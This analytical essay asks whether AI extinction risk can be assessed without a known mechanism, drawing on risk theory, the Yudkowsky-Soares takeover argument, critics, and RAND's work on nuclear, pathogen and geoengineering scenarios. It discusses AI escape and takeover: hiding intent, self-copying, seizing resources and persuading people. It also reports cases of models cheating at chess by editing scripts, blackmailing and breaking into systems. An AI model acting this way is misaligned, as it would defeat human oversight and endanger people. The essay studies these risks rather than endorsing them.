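# Can extinction risk from AI be assessed when no one knows how it would happen?

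## What does it mean to assess a risk that has never happened?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause the death of every human being. The worry mostly concerns systems that do not yet exist, often called superintelligent, which would outperform people at almost any intellectual task. According to Gulf News, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of top US laboratories, signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. No such event has occurred, and few of those who fear it claim to know how it would happen. Engineers, insurers and regulators routinely use standard methods to assess rare dangers. How far those methods apply to extinction risk from AI is an open question.

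The question became a public quarrel on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at the AI developers OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". The post drew more than 150 million views in two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", in a post that Axios quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both men were talking about future models. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", as International Business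 Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

Neither man said much about how it would happen. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not spell out a scenario. When an interviewer pressed Coxon, he mentioned a new virus and a hacking spree against critical infrastructure, and he wrote on X that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Ian Bremmer, a political scientist writing for GZERO Media, called the argument "vague". Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific", though he also wanted governments to regulate.

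Forlini also used the word "vague", but unlike Bremmer she was asking for evidence of misconduct inside the companies, a project to shut down, and a law to pass. Documents of that kind could show that a company was negligent without answering Bremmer's question. Bremmer also pointed out that frightening claims suit companies about to sell shares to the public. That applies less to Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic stock, and a speaker's motive does not settle whether an AI system could kill everyone.

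### Three questions, one of them unanswered

Risk analysts have a fairly settled idea of what an assessment contains. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The US nuclear regulator still defines risk as the combined answer to these three, on the NRC's page *Risk*. In Kaplan and Garrick's notation each scenario *s* comes with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

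R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They objected to the common practice of multiplying probability by damage, because the product makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. Their method sorts the rows by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting with the worst row. The resulting curve gives, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that bad.

Extinction sits at the far end of such a curve, so Hubinger's figure is the summed probability of every row in which everyone dies. A reactor analyst reaches a total by filling in the rows and adding their probabilities, whereas Hubinger gave the total without the rows. He gave a likelihood, and the consequence is extinction by definition, but the column headed "what can go wrong" is nearly empty.

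A risk can sometimes be assessed even if the event has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* treats the probability of an extinction-level impact as stable across reasonable scientific frameworks. Astronomers know what sort of object would do the damage and roughly how. Extinction from AI has neither a precedent nor a known mechanism, which is why *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* holds that past events cannot be used to estimate its probability.

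Kaplan and Garrick faced a version of this difficulty. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known analysis of accidents at nuclear plants, complained that any list of scenarios is finite while the possibilities are infinite, so the real worry is what the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point and added a row to the table, numbered N+1 and labelled "other". The analyst must then assign that row a probability, and can always use as evidence the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. They added that unforeseen scenarios cannot count against reactors alone, since every alternative to reactors has some too. The same holds for AI. Anthropic has argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. That outcome would also have unforeseen scenarios.

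An "other" category is less useful for assessing extinction risk from AI than it was for reactors. Engineers who know a reactor's pipes and pumps can list most of the ways it could fail, so "other" covers only the remainder. For extinction by AI, it might cover nearly all of the risk. The absence of past disasters is also weak evidence of safety, because years without superintelligent systems don't test how dangerous such systems would be.

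A number like Hubinger's is meaningful if probability is read as a degree of confidence, which is how Kaplan and Garrick used the term. They distinguished it from frequency, the outcome of repeated trials. They defined the scale with a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who says "10%" is as confident as he would be of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower. Abbass is right that Hubinger's number isn't based on repeated trials, and a report of confidence is only as good as the knowledge it rests on.

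### Which harm is in dispute?

Even the question of consequences has a clear answer only when everyone is talking about the same harm, and in September people were often talking about different harms.

*Extinction risk* is the chance that every human dies. For example, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP that an out-of-control AI could use robots to make and spread new pathogens if people were in its way.

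*Existential risk* is broader than extinction risk because it also covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that pursues an attractive goal and creates a "false utopia", in which, as Gulf News quotes him, "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost". People might still be alive in it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves judges extinction to be a useful concept that does not cover all the cases of interest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes literal extinction from the collapse of civilization and from permanent human disempowerment.

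*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large harm short of extinction, though laws and reports differ on how large the harm must be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example the same month when he warned that a swarm of AI agents might soon take over the internet with a network of infected machines and do billions of dollars of damage.

Speakers do not always distinguish these outcomes. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad. One candidate is domination by machines, but that threatens human control rather than human life, so assessing it requires different evidence. The term "omnicidal" is also loose. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving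 Artificial Intelligence*, use it for events that kill all *or almost all* humans, so a disaster with a few thousand survivors would count.

Bremmer and Coxon nearly agree about present AI systems but disagree about future ones, and specifically about extinction. Bremmer expects what he calls "crisis risks" from AI, among them bioweapons and mass hacking, which could kill people without ending civilization. Coxon told CNN that the worst that current models can do is hack into things and perhaps damage infrastructure. Russell holds that human misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two and that extinction is a serious danger later.

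*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that imprecise terms may also explain part of the spread in experts' estimates. But some of the disagreement is about the arguments themselves. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and calls them "sci-fi". Hubinger means those arguments literally, so clearer definitions will not resolve his disagreement with Guerrero-Saade.

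### Chance, ignorance and the half-seen die

Lohn uses a die roll to illustrate the kinds of uncertainty involved. A player about to roll a six-sided die has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. How likely is the player to roll a star?

Part of the player's uncertainty comes from the roll. Analysts call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, the uncertainty of chance, and it would remain even if the player could see all six faces. The rest comes from the hidden faces. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, the uncertainty of ignorance, and turning the die over would remove it. Because the two are mixed, the player can defend several answers for the probability of a star. Counting only the visible star gives 1/6, assuming all three hidden faces have stars gives 4/6, and assuming the hidden faces resemble the visible ones gives 1/3. Someone told only a single "probability of a star"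 cannot tell which of these the speaker had in mind.

Extinction by AI is harder to assess than Lohn's die because nobody has yet seen a starred face. Suppose all three visible faces are blank. A player who extrapolates from them would put the chance of rolling a star at zero, while a player who considers the three hidden faces could put it anywhere up to 3/6. Both players have the same evidence, so their disagreement is entirely about the hidden faces.

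Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics, but he thinks ignorance dominates for existential risk from AI. He gives an example that mixes measurable frequency with ignorance. In one analysis, AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. How far real leaders in a real crisis would defer to such advice is unknown, and running more simulations would not reveal it.

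In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of ignorance in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them odds. The player is in this position if they know that every hidden face is either a star or a blank, but not how many there are of each. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that advanced AI leaves analysts in a worse position, *deep ambiguity*, in which they cannot list all the possible events. For the player, this would mean that the hidden faces may carry marks nobody has thought of. Probabilities have to add up to one over a set of distinct outcomes that someone can describe, and under deep ambiguity no one can complete that set.

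Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI risk with medicine. A new drug may harm the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how serious it is, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count such cases. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet seen, and those unimagined. An analyst cannot separately estimate the risk of a catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

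Deep ambiguity does not quite rule out a figure like Hubinger's. "Star" and "anything else" cover every result of the roll, however strange the other marks. In the same way, either AI kills everyone within ten years or it does not, so a person can give that outcome a probability without contradiction even if no one can list its possible causes. But without that list, the person can't build up the number in the usual way, and a critic who thinks 10% is too high has no particular entry to dispute. Deep ambiguity may be a bigger problem for assessing catastrophic risk, where both the size of the loss and its cause are unknown.

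### What "no one knows how" can mean

Much of the September argument was about the complaint that no one can say how AI would kill everyone. The complaint can mean at least three things.

The claim that no one knows how AI would cause extinction can mean that nobody has described a *pathway*, a chain of causes leading from an AI system to the harm. That is false. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes, people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. Besides engineered pathogens, Russell has suggested that an AI might provoke a nuclear war by hacking early-warning systems. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy to answer the question "But how?". They sort events that would kill all humans into five categories, based on whether anyone intends the killing and, if so, who, and they say that any such event must fall into at least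 one. The claim is sound, but the categories are complete in the same way that Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row makes a list complete, which doesn't show whether any of the pathways would work. Still, a reference to a published pathway is enough to answer someone who believes that none has ever been proposed.

Guerrero-Saade needs a different reply, because he knows the stories and finds none of them convincing. Bremmer is probably in the same position, since he quoted Coxon's virus and hacking examples and was unmoved. To answer them, somebody has to test a pathway step by step, often with knowledge from outside computing. Benthall makes this point by breaking risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability (R = H × E × V). In the story of an AI-designed virus, he observes, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI researchers cannot establish whether a virus could kill everybody. Gulf News reports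 that researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, tested one pathway and concluded that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in command systems, but that this might change if AI entered the chain of decision. Such a finding applies to a stated time and condition, and other people can correct it. Each refuted pathway ought to lower anyone's estimate of the risk, but some pathways remain unknown.

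The remaining possibility is that there are too many pathways to choose from. Coxon's remark about the difficulty of conveying scenarios can be read this way, and Russell goes further, saying that chimpanzees could probably not list the ways humans might wipe them out. Examining one more scenario does not answer this claim, because it does not depend on any particular scenario. It has to be argued as a claim about the total probability of all the pathways. If four of a die's six faces carry stars, a star is likely to land upwards even though nobody can say which face it will be. But the number of pathways proves little by itself, since a thousand pathways with a chance of one in a billion each add up to at most one in a million. Pathways can also depend on the same step, such as an AI system escaping human control, and if that step is unlikely, so are all the pathways that need it. An argument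 from the number of pathways therefore also needs a reason to think that some of them would succeed, even if nobody can say which.

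## Can a threat be recognised without knowing how it would be carried out?

The simplest argument that a threat can be recognised without knowing how it would be carried out comes from Stuart Russell, who remarked that chimpanzees could not name every method humans might use against them. A chimpanzee that doesn't know what a rifle is is in just as much danger from one. People may be in the same position with a future AI system, which in Russell's example, reported by Gulf News, might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

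Humans have been able to kill every chimpanzee for generations, yet chimpanzees still exist. Russell's comparison shows that a weaker party's failure to name a method of attack is poor evidence of safety, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the stronger party will attack.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use chess to argue more boldly that an outcome can be predicted even when the steps leading to it cannot. A novice playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can predict who will win but not which moves Stockfish will make, since anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, extends this to AI systems that act in the world, saying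 that the smarter the system, the harder it is to foresee what it will do and the easier it is to foresee that it will get what it is aiming at. Adler's review of the book explains that Yudkowsky and Soares call the moves a "hard call" and the result an "easy call", much as anyone can say that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water without tracking its molecules. The book also tells a long story about how disaster might happen, but according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the story comes with the caveat that it is only an example.

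### Predicting the end without the steps

Astronomers predict an eclipse by calculating forwards from where the planets are now. Yudkowsky described a different kind of prediction in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. A local friend drives a traveller to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The traveller doesn't know which way the friend will turn at each junction but is confident of reaching the airport. That confidence requires the traveller to believe that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

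*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the same idea, adds an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose a novice playing Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, can only assign a 5% chance to each of its 20 legal moves. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with the same odds. The novice's forecast of the next move is identical for both opponents, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. His forecast of the result must therefore come from knowing that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to a win, not from his forecasts of the moves. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, but one by Deep Blue is probably a good move that the novice missed.

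So a person can reasonably be more confident of an outcome than of any route to it. But the novice knows Deep Blue's goal, and the chess story rests on several other assumptions that someone worried about AI has to argue for.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Ability.* Someone builds an AI system that far surpasses humanity at predicting events and steering them.
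2. *Conflict.* The system has goals that it can achieve better if humans do not survive.
3. *Means.* The system has, or can get, the physical means to kill everyone.
4. *No correction.* People do not change or stop the system before it acts.

If all four hold, everyone dies, and we can conclude this without knowing how. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, reads the book in a similar way. He finds three claims in it: that AI will have unintended goals, that humans will stand in the way of those goals, and that AI will be capable enough to kill everyone. He separately discusses the idea that engineers get only one attempt. The argument covers only systems that escape control, so the danger of people using AI to build a weapon needs a different argument.

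Moderate doubts about each premise add up. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has estimated probabilities for a chain of this kind. A sceptic's combined probability can still be worrying. Giving each premise a one in three chance results in 1 in 81, a little over 1%, and Adler, who is not certain that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, thinks even a 1–2% risk would be outlandish to tolerate.

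### Why people trust the chess prediction

Chess programs have a long record. Chess organisations turn results into Elo ratings, and the gap *D* between two players' ratings gives the weaker player's expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blogger and amateur player rated at about 1100, used ratings to estimate the chance of beating Stockfish 14, rated at about 3549. It came to 1 in 1.3 million. Nobody can do this sum for humanity against a superintelligent system, because the two have never played.

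A better parallel is the time before chess programs had such a record. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978. As *Chess and Informatics* recounts, he won the deciding match 4.5–1.5, and Deep Blue did not defeat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. All three men would surely have agreed in 1968 that a much stronger program would win. They disagreed about when one would exist, and the chess analogy does not help answer that question.

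A rating also doesn't capture everything about ability. *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) quotes a short story in which a character pictures skill as many small arrows that mostly point in the same direction, though some may point the other way. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish misjudges, although it can still easily beat any human over a whole game. The ability premise therefore requires an AI system to be better at enough of what decides the contest, not at everything, and nobody has a list of what that would be outside chess.

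Chess also has fixed rules. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock over the board. Language models are less confined. When Palisade Research told several of them to win against Stockfish, many cheated by using Stockfish to choose their moves or by overwriting the game's scripts, according to Fortune (2025).

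The absence of fixed rules gives an AI system more ways to win, but it also makes the world harder for everyone to predict, including the system. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the second point in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Both chess players see the whole board, and the simple rules let a program look many moves ahead, whereas generals work with poor information and their plans seldom survive a battle. How much intelligence helps depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, it makes almost no difference beyond a certain point, because any careful adult can force a draw. Chess is complicated enough to reward great skill and orderly enough for calculation to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the struggle for control of the world to resemble chess in these ways, and Lee doubts that it does.

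### The missing objective

The objective is the hardest part of the chess example to carry over to AI. Stockfish's programmers designed it to win, and a win for Stockfish is a loss for its opponent. The friend driving to the airport also has a known goal, but his success hurts nobody. From competence alone, we can predict only that a system will achieve its goal.

No one knows what a superintelligent system would aim at. The usual case for the conflict premise, summarised in *New Humanist*, rests on misalignment and instrumental convergence. Misalignment means that the system's goals may differ from ours. Instrumental convergence means that a superintelligence will gather resources and remove obstacles whatever its goal, and humans could be both. Because the goal is unknown, the argument depends on instrumental convergence. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine,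 whose finder could recognise pipes and power cables without knowing what the machine was for. On this view, we can predict that an AI system will need energy and materials even if we can't predict its purpose. The argument doesn't require the system to have feelings. As *Lawfare* explains, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win simply because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning.

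For misalignment, they rely on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out rich food, and their descendants love ice cream, though nobody could have predicted that they would want it cold. They argue that training will likewise leave AI systems with goals that nobody intended. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison. Evolution can act only on the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. Barnett et al. think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

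This seriously weakens the evolution analogy, but it leaves open how well trained goals hold up in situations unlike the training. Palisade's models, which cheated at chess, are a small example of how a system can pursue the goal it was given in ways few people would want. But cheating at chess is very different from having a goal that requires everyone's death. There is some evidence for the first half of the conflict premise, that goals go astray, but very little for the second, that they go astray in ways fatal to humans.

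### An extra queen

The means premise assumes a pathway, although the argument is supposed to work without one. If a system could get the means to kill everyone, at least one pathway must exist, even if nobody names it. In an ordinary game of chess a route to checkmate plainly exists, but a player with only a king has none, however intelligent that player is.

titotal tested what happens in between by removing pieces from Stockfish's side. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten to an amateur who would otherwise have had a one-in-a-million chance. Without two bishops it lost about half. Without a rook it lost about one game in fifty, and without a knight it won every time. The queen works as a handicap because it is a lead that grows. On the usual scale of piece values titotal began with 39 points against 30, and after even trades of all the bishops and knights would have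 27 against 18.

The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who compared humanity to an amateur playing a grandmaster and concluded that the details of the fight hardly matter. The details do matter if one side starts with far more material. The experiment doesn't settle how large humanity's lead would be. titotal concedes that secrecy, betrayal and new technology all favour the smarter side in real life, but notes that humanity has the world's armies and that the AI system would depend on electricity and servers that people run. A lead also helps only those who can use it. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who was a strong chess player, even when he played without a queen. One reader objected that the human player knows a game is in progress, while a hostile AI system would stay hidden until it was sure of winning.

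Lee gives the historical examples of Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, who helped the Allies win the Second World War but gained little political power, because their ideas were useless without a state to enrich the uranium and intercept the messages. He also sees a contradiction in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They say that evolution is so complicated that no one, however clever, could predict its results, but they also guess that a superintelligence would "crack the secrets of DNA" within a week. If living things are that unpredictable, Lee argues, even a superintelligence will have to run experiments, which take time.

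He also suggests that people could get advice from a second AI system, just as a chess player can beat Stockfish about half the time by copying the moves of another Stockfish. That would help only if the adviser were trustworthy and nearly as capable. If current training produces goals that nobody intended, the adviser will have them too. One system can also gain a lead over another quickly, at least in games. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned without human games, overtook Stockfish after less than a day of training.

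Lee accepts part of the book's argument. Adler quotes him as fully agreeing that an AI system will probably copy itself out of a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and do significant damage. But he doubts that it could go on to kill everyone. Lee seems to be right that intelligence doesn't automatically confer physical power. But a system's owners can also give it power, and Barnett and colleagues themselves note that people often give AI systems new tools and abilities.

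### One try or many?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the last premise by dividing history into two periods. In the first, the AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, so engineers can test their ideas and fix mistakes. In the second, it is strong enough to do both, and any method of control must already work, because engineers cannot test it under these conditions before failure becomes fatal.

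Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They observe that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle ground, where people can notice and correct problems. They say this happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as the models became much more obedient while OpenAI released them and patched their faults. In an appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons. If the dragons roast their keepers once they are fully grown, they argue, it hardly matters how slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how they mature.

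The two sides partly fail to address each other's arguments. Gradual progress allows many corrections, but only of faults that people can see. If a system behaves well because it is weak, practice on weak systems will miss the fault that matters most. People could plan to detect such a system early and switch it off, but Adler notes that the detection plan would then have to work the first time. He says he is torn, since extra safeguards ought to help somewhat. Whether they do depends on how often dangerous motives show up early, which people can study in existing systems.

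### Could anything prove the argument wrong?

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones.

Strictly speaking, a single superintelligence built with current methods would refute the claim in the book's title if it left people alive. Yudkowsky's claim about Kasparov was testable in the same way, since a loss by Kasparov would count against it. But nobody should run the AI test, and if the title's claim is true, nobody would survive to record the result.

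When no one knows how a threat would be carried out, the obvious alternative is to look at how existing systems behave, but the two sides interpret that evidence differently. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as the model Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail is a thoroughly human thing to do. But a system with ordinary human ruthlessness and superhuman ability would also be dangerous, so whether its drives are alien matters less for extinction risk than they suggest. Their stronger point is that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendliness is "not very much evidence" about their underlying drives.

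That answer is acceptable only if "not very much" is more than zero. If bad behaviour counts in favour of a theory, good behaviour has to count against it. Suppose someone is 50% confident in the conflict premise, expects a 20% chance that a test will reveal blackmail, and would become 60% confident if it did. A clean result must then lower their confidence to 47.5%, since 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 47.5% = 50%. That drop is small, but the total drop after many independent clean tests would not be.

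Barnett and colleagues also compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because people trust the cookies after eating many other colleagues' cookies, and there is no such record for superintelligent systems. The lack of a record is a problem for optimists too. Two people who expect the same highly capable, goal-directed AI but disagree about whether it will spare humanity may agree about everything they can observe before the outcome. In that case, neither can refute the other in advance or justify much confidence.

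The economist Tyler Cowen argues against the pessimists that no one can foresee where AI will lead, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He says people who reason about it from a blank slate grow gloomier, because destruction is much easier to describe than how things hold together. His warning applies best to elaborate stories of doom, but it also has some force against the conflict premise, which rests on a chain of reasoning about minds nobody has encountered. However, if the future is unforeseeable, that is no reason to expect survival either.

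A related objection is that the argument would work just as well for aliens, since its logic is equally good if "alien fleet" replaces "AI system" in the four premises. Barnett and colleagues make a similar point when they criticise theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings". If hostile and vastly superior aliens arrived with the means to kill everyone, and nobody could stop them, people would be right to be afraid without knowing the method. Few people worry about this because nothing suggests that such a fleet is coming. Companies, however, are openly trying to build superintelligent AI, and OpenAI, as Adler notes, now calls itself a "superintelligence research company". The objection doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that the chess analogy adds no probability of its own, and that any reason to worry more about AI than about aliens has to come from evidence for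 the premises.

### Evidence for and against the premises

If the argument is sound, a critic such as Ian Bremmer should say which premise he rejects instead of demanding "tell me exactly how". Believers, in turn, must defend those premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on "unexamined premises", and pointing to Stockfish again will not answer that charge. Observations can count for or against each premise, though none would settle the matter alone.

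| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI systems beat teams of experts at many unrelated practical tasks, and their lead keeps growing | Progress stalls for years, or the lead disappears on tasks with hidden information and slow experiments |
| Conflict | Systems trained in different ways pursue unintended goals at people's expense when circumstances change | Trained goals stay stable in unfamiliar situations, including when systems could break rules unseen |
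| Means | Systems obtain money, computing power or laboratory work without permission | Defenders hold off much more capable attackers, or specialists show that every route needs something a system cannot get |
| No correction | Systems hide abilities or resist changes, or dangerous abilities appear suddenly | Developers repeatedly find planted faults in increasingly capable systems before those faults do harm |

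In July 2026, OpenAI systems operating outside human supervision broke into the AI repository Hugging Face. This modestly supports the means premise, though breaking into a computer network is far from being able to reach every person.

Evidence about developers' ability to correct faults is the hardest to interpret. Each fault they catch shows that they can catch faults, but also that their methods keep producing them. Planted faults help because the researchers know how many there are to find. If one team hides ten bad goals in a model and another finds nine, the success rate is 90%. But that rate applies only to the kinds of fault that people know how to plant, in systems still weak enough to study.

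## What do concrete extinction scenarios show when they are worked through?

In the May 2025 RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether AI could kill everyone using any of three methods of mass killing. They started as sceptics. Vermeer, a physical scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than "AI doom".

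They tried to refute their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They expected it to hold because humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, but one convincing scenario would be enough to refute it. The scenario had to end in the death of everyone, not just the collapse of civilization. For the sake of the exercise, they assumed that an AI system would try to kill everyone (the conflict premise in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument) and examined only whether it could succeed (the means premise).

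### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering

One of the two findings from the nuclear case concerns whether AI could start a nuclear war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team considered three ways this could happen: a government could make AI part of the decision chain, an AI system could deceive the people with authority to launch, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. RAND judged that existing safeguards prevent AI from starting a nuclear war, but that judgement could become outdated.

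Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if every safeguard failed and an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This conclusion rests on physics and geography, so a more intelligent AI system would not change it.

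Other experts are less sure that nuclear war would leave survivors. In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health sorted hundreds of threats into a pyramid. It put "nuclear conflict with nuclear famine" and the malicious use of AI in the top tier, for threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100, according to Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*. The likelihood of both remains low, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). Nuclear war can belong in the top tier even if it would most likely leave survivors, since it might still, with bad luck, kill everyone. But the ranking doesn't show how a famine would reach the last surviving community.

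RAND's team was less reassuring about disease. No natural plague has come close to ending the species, but the team judged that engineered pathogens could probably kill almost everyone they infect and that AI could help spread them quickly. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves. The team could not decide whether engineered pandemics were a likely extinction risk and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

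The third case was malicious geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to do harm. Vermeer's team does not think AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Releasing less of them than the world's yearly output of plastic would leave people nowhere to live. The team calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted in The Sociable. The team adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

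The team failed to refute the hypothesis largely because of the word "conclusively". They found one way to kill everyone in which AI's role was unclear, and another scenario in which AI's role was clearer but the outcome was uncertain. That is a much weaker result than "AI could not kill everyone", and Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could one day do it.

### Why the last survivors decide the question

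A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80,000,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

The line between catastrophe and extinction therefore falls somewhere near the bottom of the table. Whether humanity goes extinct can depend on the difference between killing 99.99% of people and killing 99.99999%, which hardly matters for most other purposes.

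Lethality is only part of the calculation. If *r* is the share of people a disease reaches and *l* is the share of those it kills, the number of survivors is

survivors = 8 billion × (1 − r × l)

A disease that kills everyone who catches it (*l* = 1) but misses one person in 10,000 (*r* = 0.9999) also leaves 800,000 people alive. Making it deadlier would not kill any of them, because they never caught it.

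Where the survivors are also matters. If one person in 10,000 survives at random, a city of a million is left with 100 people, who may struggle to feed themselves or find anyone else, but an island of 5,000 that the disease never reaches keeps its families, boats and gardens. A plan to cause extinction has to reach the most isolated communities, and it is hard to tell from the average death rate whether it would.

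The RAND report acknowledges two complications. First, an attacker could combine methods, so that none of them would have to be as thorough. If two independent disasters each spared one person in 10,000, only about 80 people would survive both. The true figure would probably be much higher, because the disasters would not be independent. A remote community that escaped one would have a good chance of escaping the other. Second, a small population is more vulnerable to later disasters. A volcanic winter that today's civilization could endure might kill a few thousand remaining people. If they lived on but never recovered, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

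### What an AI system would need

Killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. By then the people who run power stations and repair data centres would be dead or gone, and an AI system that depended on them would stop working. This is the reason for one of the four things that, according to Scientific American, the RAND team thinks an AI system would need in order to wipe out humanity:

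- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer says that an AI system that lacked any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI systems more autonomous and have seen some of them scheme and deceive.

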